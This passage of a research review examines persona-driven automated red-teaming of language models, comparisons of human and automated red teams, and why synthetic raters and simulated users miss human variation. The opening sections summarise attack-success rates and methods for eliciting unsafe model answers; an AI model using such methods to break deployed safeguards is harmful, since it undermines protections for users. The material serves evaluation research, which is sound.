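The 2025 study tested one model, GPT-4o, which also rewrote the prompts and judged the answers. A follow-up, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), kept GPT-4o in those two roles but tested six models from three companies. The success rate is the share of prompts that drew an answer GPT-4o rated unsafe.

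| Personas | Success rate, 2025 | Diversity, 2025 | Success rate, 2026 | Diversity, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus) | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Expert: political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| User: stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| User: yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
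| Generated users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

The gain of up to 144% reported in the 2025 paper came from a single expert persona, whose prompts were less diverse than those written without personas. Across the six models in 2026, the same persona raised the success rate by 68%. The two fixed ordinary-user personas did slightly worse than no persona. Generated expert personas gave the best balance, raising the success rate by 46% and diversity by 7%.

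The diversity score measures how few words the prompts share. "How do I cook rice?" and "What's the best way to prepare basmati?" have no words in common, so they count as completely different even though they ask for much the same thing. "How do I cook rice?" and "How do I cook fish?" share four words out of five, so they count as similar even though the answers differ. A high score therefore doesn't mean the prompts reveal many kinds of faults.

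The 2025 paper adds a measure that comes closer to showing whether prompts expose different faults. For each successful prompt, it finds the most similar failed prompt and computes the difference between their embeddings. The variation among these differences gives some idea of whether the prompts succeeded for different reasons. But the measure still compares the prompts' text rather than the faults they exposed.

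Another figure in the same paper suggests that some of the extra success was repetition. The search ran for 200 rounds of ten prompts each. Without personas, 11% of prompts succeeded and 44% of rounds had at least one success, or about 2.5 successes per successful round. With generated experts, the success rate doubled to 23%, but the share of rounds with any success rose only to 47%, so the gain came mostly from having more successes in each successful round, about 4.9 on average. Rounds are only a rough guide to coverage, however, because several can aim for the same cell.

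The fixed expert with the 28% success rate did better on this measure, succeeding at least once in 78% of rounds. So using fewer distinct words doesn't prove narrower coverage either. Someone would have to sort the unsafe answers by the fault that caused them to settle this, and neither paper reports doing so.

### What practitioners did with the tool

For the 2026 study, Deng and colleagues also gave 11 professional AI evaluators an interface that let them write their own personas. They first rewrote prompts by hand, then used fixed categories of risk and style, and finally worked with personas for about 30 minutes.

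All but one participant wrote a persona based on themselves, usually including their hobbies. When participants invented someone else, they focused on skills and expertise. They were more reluctant to push towards harmful content when the persona was based on themselves. One said that writing in the third person felt more like an experiment.

All 11 participants were surprised by some of the directions the model took with their personas, and all of them edited the results. Those who edited more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Both correlations are very uncertain with so few people, and writing personas left less time for editing. Participants also all used the three methods in the same order, so practice may explain part of their success with the last one.

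One participant said most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it. Participants broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human testers. The 2025 paper similarly states that its method isn't designed to reproduce what testers with those backgrounds would try.

### More successes can mean fewer kinds of problem

An automated red team can find many problems but miss whole categories of them. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) used an automated red team to search OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B for six categories of problem. It found 47 problems across all six. When they removed the requirement to cover every category, it still found 44, but in only two categories.

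Success rates are a poor guide to whether automated red teams can replace human ones. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses 214,271 attempts at 30 security challenges on a public platform. Automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But the challenges had preset goals, so participants could not gain by finding new kinds of problems. Only 5.2% of users automated their attempts, and they may well have been more skilled than the rest.

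A fair comparison would have the human and automated teams test the same version of the same model on the same budget. Whether that budget is set in prompts or in time matters, because a program can get through a thousand prompts in a few minutes, while a person would need days. The researchers would then sort all the problems into shared categories, without knowing which team had found them, and count the overlap. If people find 12 problems and a program finds 47, dropping the people could lose anywhere from none to all 12 of their problems, depending on how many the program also found.

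Wei and colleagues come closest to testing this for a language model. With the same number of queries, three human experts found 12 problems and the automated red team found 47, with more in each of six categories. This is fairly good evidence that automation finds problems in given categories faster. But the researchers built the search around those categories, and their table has no column for other problems. Results from three safety experts are also weak evidence of what a varied group would find. The paper doesn't report how many of the same problems the two teams found, so together they may have found anywhere from 47 to 59.

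The best example of counting overlap comes from ordinary computer security. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to find weaknesses in identical copies of a computer network. Half could use an AI coding agent, and the other half worked without AI. The researchers also ran the same agent on its own. They checked all the findings and merged them into a catalogue of 128.

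| Who found it | Distinct findings |
|---|---|
| Both groups of people | 46 |
| Only people with AI help | 58 |
| Only people without AI help | 16 |
| Only the agent working alone | 8 |

The agent found 22 weaknesses on its own, far more than the average of 5.6 for people without AI help. But those 20 people found 62 between them, which shows how much different people add. The agent had only one run, however, and more runs would presumably have found more. It also found eight weaknesses that people missed.

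Of the 16 weaknesses found only without AI help, ten were of high severity and one was critical. Chance explains some of this difference, since two groups of 20 unaided people would also miss some of each other's findings. A good study would first measure the overlap between two unaided teams. AI help may also have made people more alike, since Yu and colleagues report that attack paths tended to converge among people using the same agent. Each finding in the AI-assisted group came from 2.9 people on average, compared with 1.8 in the unaided group, although groups that find more will naturally overlap more.

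None of these studies tests the same language model with both a persona-driven red team and a varied group of people, then counts the problems that both found. There is therefore very little direct evidence on whether such a red team can replace a varied group of people.

### Do testers' backgrounds matter?

A weakness in a network exists no matter who looks for it, but people may disagree about whether an answer is hateful. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such judgments depend on a person's background. In the study, 225 people in the United States tried to make a chatbot break its rules. Some of the rules covered hate speech and stereotypes about groups defined by race and gender. Members of the targeted group made half of the attempts to break those rules, and outsiders made the other half. Both members and outsiders then judged the conversations.

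| | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Judged that the chatbot broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Judged that it broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |
| Made the chatbot break the rule they were assigned | 26% | 29% |

Only the difference on hate speech is statistically significant. Across both rules, members saw a violation in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39%. (The paper's text gives 30% for outsiders, which doesn't match its tables.) Members more often objected to indirect references and to stereotypes that sound like compliments, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user had said.

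Background therefore affected what people counted as a failure, but had no clear effect on their ability to cause one. Background could still matter for finding problems, because the instructions told each tester which rule to break and which group to target, and personal experience would probably influence those choices most.

The results also matter for automated red teams, because the search keeps the prompts that its judge scores highly. If the judge rates conversations as someone outside the affected group would, it may rate a subtle insult as safe. The search then discards the prompt that produced the insult and never builds on it. More varied personas can't correct this, because the prompt is discarded after the personas have been used to generate it. Testing the red team therefore includes checking the judge's ratings against those of people in the affected groups.

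For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, a background that carries a stigma in hiring, dating and marriage. Participants could draw on their own experience as they tried to get chatbots to express this prejudice. One based a test on the difficulty of finding work as a private tutor in areas where parents want someone from a prestigious university.

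The participants themselves judged 52 of 82 attempts successful. The study had no comparison group of outsiders or programs, so it can't show that either would have missed these problems. It does show the kind of knowledge a general list of harms could easily leave out.

Participants' distress rose sharply during the 45-minute task, and afterwards they thought that others valued their group less. Five of the 20 reacted strongly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. It might be sensible for people to identify the prejudice and check a sample of answers, while a program makes most of the attempts.

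### Human red teams have gaps too

Human red teamers don't necessarily find a wider range of problems than automated ones, because someone usually tells them what to look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the instructions from five real human exercises to name different harms. An automated attacker then followed each version against five models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under test (1.31). Both figures are rough because the study covered only three types of harm and five models. People might also respond to the instructions differently than the automated attacker did.

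Weidinger and colleagues found large differences in the topics that human red-teaming projects covered. They took conversations from three projects, along with conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly, and sorted them all into the same 20 topics. The projects were their own, an earlier one at Anthropic, and a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. The table shows the share of each set that fell under each of five topics.

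| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | 0% | 1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The last two topics account for 44% of the conversations that users flagged but less than 1% of those from the three projects combined. Part of the gap has causes other than testers overlooking problems. Testers in the STAR project couldn't upload files, for example, and users may flag an answer because it is useless rather than harmful. The projects also tested different models, and conversations on the same topic may reveal different faults. Even so, an automated red team that matched all three human projects perfectly would have barely tested the subjects that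 users complained about most.

Reports from users could supply some of the missing categories. But Gaikwad points out that databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so they tend to miss harms to people whose problems those outlets don't cover.

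## Which kinds of human variation go missing, and why?

Synthetic populations have gaps that adding more personas doesn't fill, because the gaps come from how developers train models and write prompts. Seven kinds of variation are especially likely to go missing.

| What goes missing | Example | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Variation within a demographic group | Two retired conservatives disagree about a joke | A group label calls up a typical member |
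| Rare and extreme views | One rater in a hundred finds a reply very offensive | Training favours typical answers |
| Irritation, inconsistency and error | A customer gives the wrong date, then snaps at the agent | Developers train chat models to be clear and helpful |
| Reasons from personal experience | Someone distrusts a form because the last one led to spam calls | The model has had no such experience |
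| Local and unwritten knowledge | Everyone in a town knows how late a guest may arrive | Little or no text describes it |
| Opinions that change after training | Voters turn against a politician after a new scandal | The training data end at a fixed date |
| Dimensions nobody specified | Someone hates being called by their first name | The persona's author didn't think of it |

Many researchers have found that models' answers vary too little overall, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists six comparisons in which they varied less than people's. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found that answers from simulated people typically spread 49% to 63% as widely as real ones in three datasets, but about as widely in a fourth, a political survey. By contrast, the claim that newly formed opinions go missing rests more on how models are built than on experiments.

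### Why training favours the typical answer

Part of the narrowing begins with human raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text, so their ratings would narrow a model even if the rest of the training worked perfectly. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, choosing pairs in which both answers were equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model was more likely to write it. The researchers describe this as

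score = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model)

where α would be zero if typical text had no advantage. They estimated it at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this may be real quality, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing is probably more typical too.

Further training then magnifies the advantage. Putting the typicality term into the second section's formula for an answer's final probability, where β is the strength of training, gives

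final probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × true quality)

Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α is 0.57 and β is 5, the power is 3.85, and the probabilities become 93.4%, 6.5% and 0.1%. The third answer used to appear one time in ten and now appears about one time in a thousand, even though it is as good as the others. These numbers are only an illustration, because the researchers measured typicality as an average per word or piece of a word, not for whole answers.

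*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes a related point about synonyms. If people have no strong preference between two words, their choices will split fairly evenly, but a model trained on those choices can end up using one word nearly all the time. Using human ratings therefore doesn't prevent this kind of narrowing.

A narrow default would do little harm if a persona could override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday dilemmas that had two reasonable answers, such as an individualist and a collectivist one. They trained three models to favour the same side every time. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, even about areas of life left out of the training. With more training, they also got worse at choosing the other side when explicitly told to.

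In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, rather than refusing to give it. Extra training on that task alone restored much of the lost ability. Some models that had stopped picking the other side's answer from a list could still argue for that side in their own words, but a synthetic rater has to pick from a list. Commercial assistants learn from many goals at once, so results from one-sided training like this probably overstate the damage to them.

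Training stages other than preference training can also narrow the range of a model's answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released copies from every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

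| Version | Imitating example answers | Direct Preference Optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Chat model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The reasoning model lost most of its diversity by imitating examples from just two other models. On prompts from PRISM, where people raise contested topics, it had lost 78% of its diversity by the end of training. The chat model started from this narrowed version. Training on examples from more sources restored some of the lost diversity, but preference training then removed more. Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of their diversity.

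Some of the lost variation is harmless because it consists of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers to one set of programming problems, only 38% of the drop in diversity remained. Contested questions have no correct answers, so the same comparison can't be made for them. Variety of wording is also a poor guide to variety of content, because the trained models' stories grew more alike even as their language became more varied.

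Narrowing isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the human data they should match, and that further fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety.

Training for helpfulness also removes bad temper and confusion, as with the simulated customer who stayed polite after the agent opened the wrong booking. Simulated people's opinions can also be too orderly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites findings that models answer too consistently, and that simulated philosophers' views on different questions fit together more neatly than real philosophers' do.

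### Text about a group and text by its members

When a prompt gives a model a persona with a group label, the model can express an outsider's idea of the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, call this misportrayal and trace it to the models' training text. People rarely state who they are when they write online. A blind person writing about immigration, for example, has little reason to mention being blind, so a model can't connect that opinion with blindness. The phrase "person with impaired vision" appears mostly in text about such people, much of it by sighted writers, so a prompt containing it steers the model towards what outsiders write.

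To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Four models from 2023 answered as members of the same groups. Scoring each model on six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons per identity for each question.

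When models were asked what it is like to have a particular identity in America, their answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to group members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The result for White people fits the explanation, since they seldom mention their own race. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

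Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought the answers closer to those of Black participants. This also fits the explanation, because people's names often appear next to text they wrote.

Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal when participants and models judged whether messages were toxic, because identity made little difference to the answers. Misportrayal is therefore better established for simulated users, who write freely, than for synthetic raters. But in the later study by Occhipinti and colleagues, a woman's profile raised synthetic offensiveness ratings, although real women didn't give higher ratings. This suggests that synthetic raters can misportray people too.

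The other problem is flattening, in which a model gives every member of a group much the same view. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, whereas one real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter complicated. Making GPT-4 more random didn't solve this, because it was writing nonsense by the time its word choice was as varied as people's.

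Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards likely text. That explanation is doubtful as it stands, because a model that predicts text does best when its probabilities match the true proportions, so a rare view should stay rare rather than vanish. Later training is a more likely cause. One of the four models was also flat even though it was trained on conversations without moralising answers, but the Olmo results show that imitating other models' answers can be enough to narrow a model.

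Newer models still understate disagreement within groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer as personas based on the demographic profiles of people who had taken two large surveys. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among the personas. Differences among people who share a political leaning therefore made up about 98.5% of the real variation, but as little as a third of the simulated variation.

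The exaggeration appeared for nearly every combination of question and group, and the larger models were no better than the smallest. Simulated groups were also two to four times as far apart as real ones. A panel like this can look diverse because its groups disagree sharply, even though each group is nearly unanimous.

### Why several models share the same gaps

Using models from different companies would help if the models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so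 did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

This correlation is what made nine judges worth about two in Kohli's test. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so

effective number = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more models with the same correlation could raise the effective number of independent models to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Using the same formula, Kohli estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent people. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective number to 1.94.

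Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each had judges from two companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that, in a test with true and false statements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. For a panel of nine, that would raise the effective number from 2.3 to 2.9.

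The obvious explanation is that developers train their models on much the same public text, and increasingly on one another's outputs. None of these studies varied the training data, so they don't prove this. Another possible explanation is that some questions are hard for everyone. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question, and found that it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 14% with a finer measure.

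### Local, unwritten and recent knowledge

Shared gaps are especially damaging on subjects that few models handle well. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of them, so on some questions the majority outvoted a correct answer. A synthetic rater that recognised a local insult could be outvoted in the same way.

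People seldom write down everyday norms that everyone around them already knows. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with surveys of how people in different societies judge 150 everyday situations. After a correction for sampling noise in the surveys, the models' estimates varied between societies only 47% to 54% as much as people's judgments did.

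Chen and colleagues found the opposite, that models exaggerate differences. The methods differ, since one study asked for estimates about whole societies and the other had models play individuals. A plausible reading is that models overstate differences that people write about a lot, such as those between American liberals and conservatives, and understate those that people rarely put into words.

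Even in a well-documented country, some knowledge is not written down. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. A large part of humanity is also barely online. Wang and colleagues point to the 37% of the world's population that had never used the internet, and to cultures that pass on knowledge mainly by word of mouth.

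Recent opinions are missing because a model's training data end on some date, and people go on changing their minds. A developer can put a news report about a scandal into the prompt, but the report doesn't contain the public's reaction to it, so the model can only extrapolate from reactions to earlier scandals. Old surveys can hide this weakness, because a model may have been trained on their published results. Chen and colleagues used only American surveys from 2016 onwards partly for that reason. A proper test needs a survey carried out after the model's training data end.

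### What nobody wrote into the persona

The model has to fill in whatever a persona's author left out, but general traits don't determine most opinions. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz but dislikes cilantro. A reader couldn't infer either preference from a profile of that person's age, education and personality.

In one dataset, GPT-4.1-mini played people whose personas included demographics, personality tests and economic preferences. It captured 13.4% of the variance between people on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions. Real people's lasting, question-specific differences were about equally large in both sets. Whoever wrote the personas may not have foreseen what the other questions would require.

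Missing information is only part of the explanation. A simple statistical formula used the same records to explain 15% of the differences between people, while the model explained 5%. The formula had the advantage of being able to learn from other participants' answers how each trait related to each question. Still, the personas evidently contained information that the model didn't use.

Describing the audience in detail may make no difference at all. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, reran 29 real tests in which 2,073 people had chosen between designs such as app screens, notifications and advertising copy. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the same designs, using one prompt that described the audience's ages, education, personalities and other known characteristics, and another that left this information out.

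The model's choices differed significantly from people's in 44% of 78 tasks with the detailed description and in 46% without it. The newer GPT-5.2 was not significantly better. But the detailed descriptions weren't always very specific. If a test had no particular target group, the researchers used figures for the general population, which a model might well assume anyway.

How the prompt framed the audience mattered much more. When GPT-4.1 generated a whole audience in batches of 20, its choices were slightly more evenly spread than people's. When it played one person at a time, its choices were far more uniform than people's and differed significantly from them in 91% of tasks. On a scale where 0 means everyone picks the same design and 1 means an even split, people averaged 0.86, the simulated audience 0.93 and the simulated individuals 0.28. The spread of a panel's answers can therefore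 depend more on the prompt's framing than on the choice of personas.

People's reasons for their choices also differed from the models'. People described their feelings and whether a design seemed personal, human or natural to them. The models' responses contained praise for general qualities such as clarity, sometimes for buttons that were identical in every option, and occasionally mentioned a vague familiarity "from other websites". They never included dislike of all the options, complaints about unfamiliar words, or objections to sharing personal information.

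All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, whose platform lets companies run such tests with real people, so they have an interest in the result. They also based their account of the reasons on their own reading of the answers. Even so, a developer would want objections like these in a rater's written comments, and a detailed profile didn't produce them.

### Is the missing variation only noise?

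Some human variation comes from tiredness, carelessness or prejudice, and alignment data may be better without it. Amin and colleagues list mood and fatigue among the reasons one person's rating is a noisy guide to a group's opinion, and Xu and Jurgens add that some paid raters choose whichever labels earn them the most money. A model that leaves all this out might give a cleaner signal.

Repeat ratings show how much of the variation is noise. Suppose the average rating of an answer is 3. One person gives it a 5 and, a month later, another 5. Someone else gives it a 5 and then a 1. Both looked equally unusual the first time, but only the first person has a lasting opinion. In general, each person's distance from the average has a stable part and a random part:

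first rating − average = stable part + first noise

second rating − average = stable part + second noise

If the noise in one distance is unrelated to the noise in the other, the two distances correlate only through their stable part, and the correlation equals the share of the variation that is stable.

Ahn and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this method to a survey that about 2,000 people had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. Of the variation between people, 61.2% was stable and 38.8% was noise. The stable part consisted of 54.8 points specific to particular questions and only 6.4 points from some people giving higher answers in general. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Most of what the model missed was therefore lasting disagreement, which averaging or more careful raters wouldn't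 remove.

The split isn't perfect, because a sincere change of mind within the month counts as noise, and misreading the question the same way twice counts as stable. The proportions may also be different when people rate a chatbot's answers instead of answering survey questions. A developer could check this cheaply by having some raters judge the same answers again a few weeks later.

Stability alone doesn't determine whether variation is worth keeping. Noise is a nuisance in ratings, but an assistant will meet tired and inconsistent users, so simulated users should sometimes behave that way too. Stable variation may not be worth keeping if it reflects prejudice, as when a rater repeatedly judges a slur harmless.

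The developer may have good reasons to exclude that rater, particularly if the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgment. If their job is to represent the public, excluding a lasting view changes whom the data represents, and repeat ratings can't show whether that is justified. With human raters, a developer can state the exclusion rule and count how many people it removes. The developer can do neither when a view is absent because the model never produces it.

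## How far can better personas and some human data close the gap?

Some views may be missing from synthetic data only because developers prompt for them badly. A model told to invent 25 varied people tends to make them all agreeable, but a better procedure might produce more variety from the same model. Human data might supply what is still missing, as recorded games did for GAMMA's artificial cooks and real messages did for simulated users.

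### A program that writes personas

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind got the best results for purely synthetic variety by using evolutionary search to improve a program that writes personas. Because the search changes the program and not the individual personas, the program can write personas for any topic, such as customers of food delivery apps in London.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first wrote 50 questionnaires on different topics, each covering two or three dimensions on which people might differ, such as budget and diet. The program takes a topic and its dimensions and produces 25 personas. It gives each persona a position on every dimension and a short description, then expands the descriptions. A smaller model, Gemma 3, plays each persona and fills in the questionnaire. The persona's average answers on each dimension place it as a point in a two- or three-dimensional space.

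Six measures score the resulting points. Four should be high: the share of the space near at least one persona, the volume of the smallest convex shape containing all the points, the average distance between personas, and the smallest distance between any two. The other two should be low: the size of the largest empty region and the divergence from an evenly spread set of points. A single measure would be easy to exploit. For example, putting half the personas in one corner and half in the opposite corner gives a large average distance but leaves most of the space empty.

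Gemini then receives some of the personas with their scores and rewrites the program's code. The search keeps the programs that do best on each measure and repeats this for 500 rounds. The search took about 25 million calls to Gemma over three days, but running the finished program takes little compute.

Most of the best programs ended up with similar changes. They use a formula to spread personas evenly over the dimensions, so the choice of personas no longer depends on the language model. They also describe beliefs and everyday decision habits, usually in the first person, instead of childhood memories.

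Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 of these personas with 1,000 real people on the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire. They also had personas react to two imaginary products, a $140-a-week meal plan and an AI assistant for people moving to London. Another model listed the problems the personas raised.

| Source of personas | Human personality range covered | Known problems found: meal plan | Known problems found: moving to London |
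|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 62.9% | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| Program rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.1% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| US population statistics (Nemotron Personas) | 51.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| Invented childhood memories | 44.0% | 61.7% | 68.9% |
| Name only | 28.1% | 15.7% | 46.9% |

Personas built from population statistics have realistic ages and jobs, but the model playing them still gives similar answers from one persona to the next. The evolved personas also matched the proportions of human answers better, although the search had aimed only for coverage. When every other method produces personas that are too alike, spreading them out improves both coverage and the match to human proportions. Only 2% of the evolved personas fell outside the human range.

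People are still considerably more varied than the evolved personas. A separate sample of real people covered 91.1% of the human range, and the personas covered about two thirds as much. The test also somewhat favoured the evolved program because, although the human answers were new to it, the Big Five Inventory was one of four questionnaires Gemini had used as models for its own.

A more basic problem is that a model's questionnaire answers don't measure behaviour. If the program describes a persona as irritable and Gemma then answers that this person is easily annoyed, the answer only restates the description. Paglieri and colleagues did find that the evolved personas showed frustration after a simulated car crash, while the others stayed polite. The product tests are also encouraging, since the personas raised practical problems such as a deposit falling due before the first salary. But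 the list of known problems contains only those that some persona raised. Nobody asked real customers, so the tests can't show what all the personas missed.

Like a red team's grid, the program also covers only the dimensions that a person or another model has named.

### Turning survey answers into preferences

Agarwal and colleagues based PLURAL, their dataset of artificial dilemmas, on the Integrated Values Survey. The survey covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and uses face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples. The current version of PLURAL draws on 100 people from each of 20 countries.

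The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to live and what is worth pursuing. They left out questions about facts, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as attending religious services. For each person and each group, they gave a language model the person's demographic profile and answers, and the model wrote a dilemma that this person might bring to an assistant, one reply that fits the person's answers, and one that goes against them.

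In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions, and the preferred reply advises against joining. A second prompt expands both replies to the length of a normal assistant's answer. With five dilemmas for each group of questions, one country yields up to 20,500 pairs of replies. Twenty countries would yield at most 410,000, fewer than the roughly 500,000 the paper reports.

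To test the data, Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on one country's pairs and gave it 900 new dilemmas. GPT-5 Mini scored its answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions, such as acceptance of hierarchy. The error is the average distance between these scores and the country's own, which come from an older study of middle managers. For India, the researchers also made training pairs from the personas that mentioned the country in PersonaHub, a very large collection of invented personas.

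| Training data for India | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | – |
| 5,000 pairs from invented personas | 1.21 | −7.0% |
| 5,000 pairs from survey answers | 1.07 | −18.1% |
| All pairs from survey answers | 0.94 | −27.7% |

The survey-based pairs reduced the error more than twice as much as the same number of persona-based pairs. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the real answers, but the survey also supplied the questions, all about values, while the invented personas came with none. Giving the personas the same survey questions and letting a model answer them would show how much the human answers add. The comparison covers only one country and one small model.

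Many people are absent from the data. The 20 countries include only one in Africa, Zimbabwe, and no Arab country. The survey's translations cover widely spoken languages, which probably excludes people who speak only a smaller language. The 100 people per country match the population on sex, age and education, but not on religion or ethnicity, so small minorities may well be missing. The answers date from 2017 to 2022.

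Training loses much of the variety in the data. The models for five countries, trained with Direct Preference Optimization, differed from one another only 18% as much as the countries did. Training them to imitate the preferred replies instead raised this to as much as 30%. Each country also gets a single model, which has to favor one side where its 100 people disagree.

### Getting to know individual raters

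A developer can also give a model much more information about one person and have it predict that person's answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. In the paper's 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

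*What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) used typed interviews with 46 adults to predict their choices in 25 dilemmas. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used actual preference data. A model predicted a rater's new choices between two replies (first reply, second reply or neutral) from up to eight of the rater's past choices and the rater's spoken reasons for them.

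| Human data about each person | What the model predicted | Accuracy without the data | Accuracy with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour interview | Survey answers | 60.4% | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | Survey answers | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | Survey answers | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| One-hour interview | Choices in dilemmas | 39.2% | 40.0% |
| Eight past judgments with reasons | Which reply is less harmful | 48.2% | 58.1% |
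| Eight past judgments with reasons | Which reply is more helpful | 50.0% | 55.8% |

The 60.4% in the first three rows comes from demographic profiles, which barely beat always guessing the most common answer (59.3%). A self-written paragraph did no better than a demographic profile. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their answers. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between 60.4% and 79.5%. Together they also made the simulated people's answers more varied, closing 57% of the gap in spread.

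The one-hour interviews were almost useless for predicting choices in dilemmas. Always guessing the majority answer was right 40.7% of the time, slightly more often than the model given the interview. To find out why, Su and colleagues used another model to search the transcripts for evidence. For 85% of the wrong predictions, it found nothing that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. People can talk for an hour about valuing both honesty and family without revealing which they would sacrifice if the two conflicted.

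The two interview studies agree more than the table suggests. In Park and colleagues' study, too, interviews and survey answers didn't help predict what people did with real money in economic games. Such data seem to be good evidence about people's attitudes but poor evidence about how they make trade-offs. Rating a chatbot's answers involves both attitudes and trade-offs, and neither study tested it.

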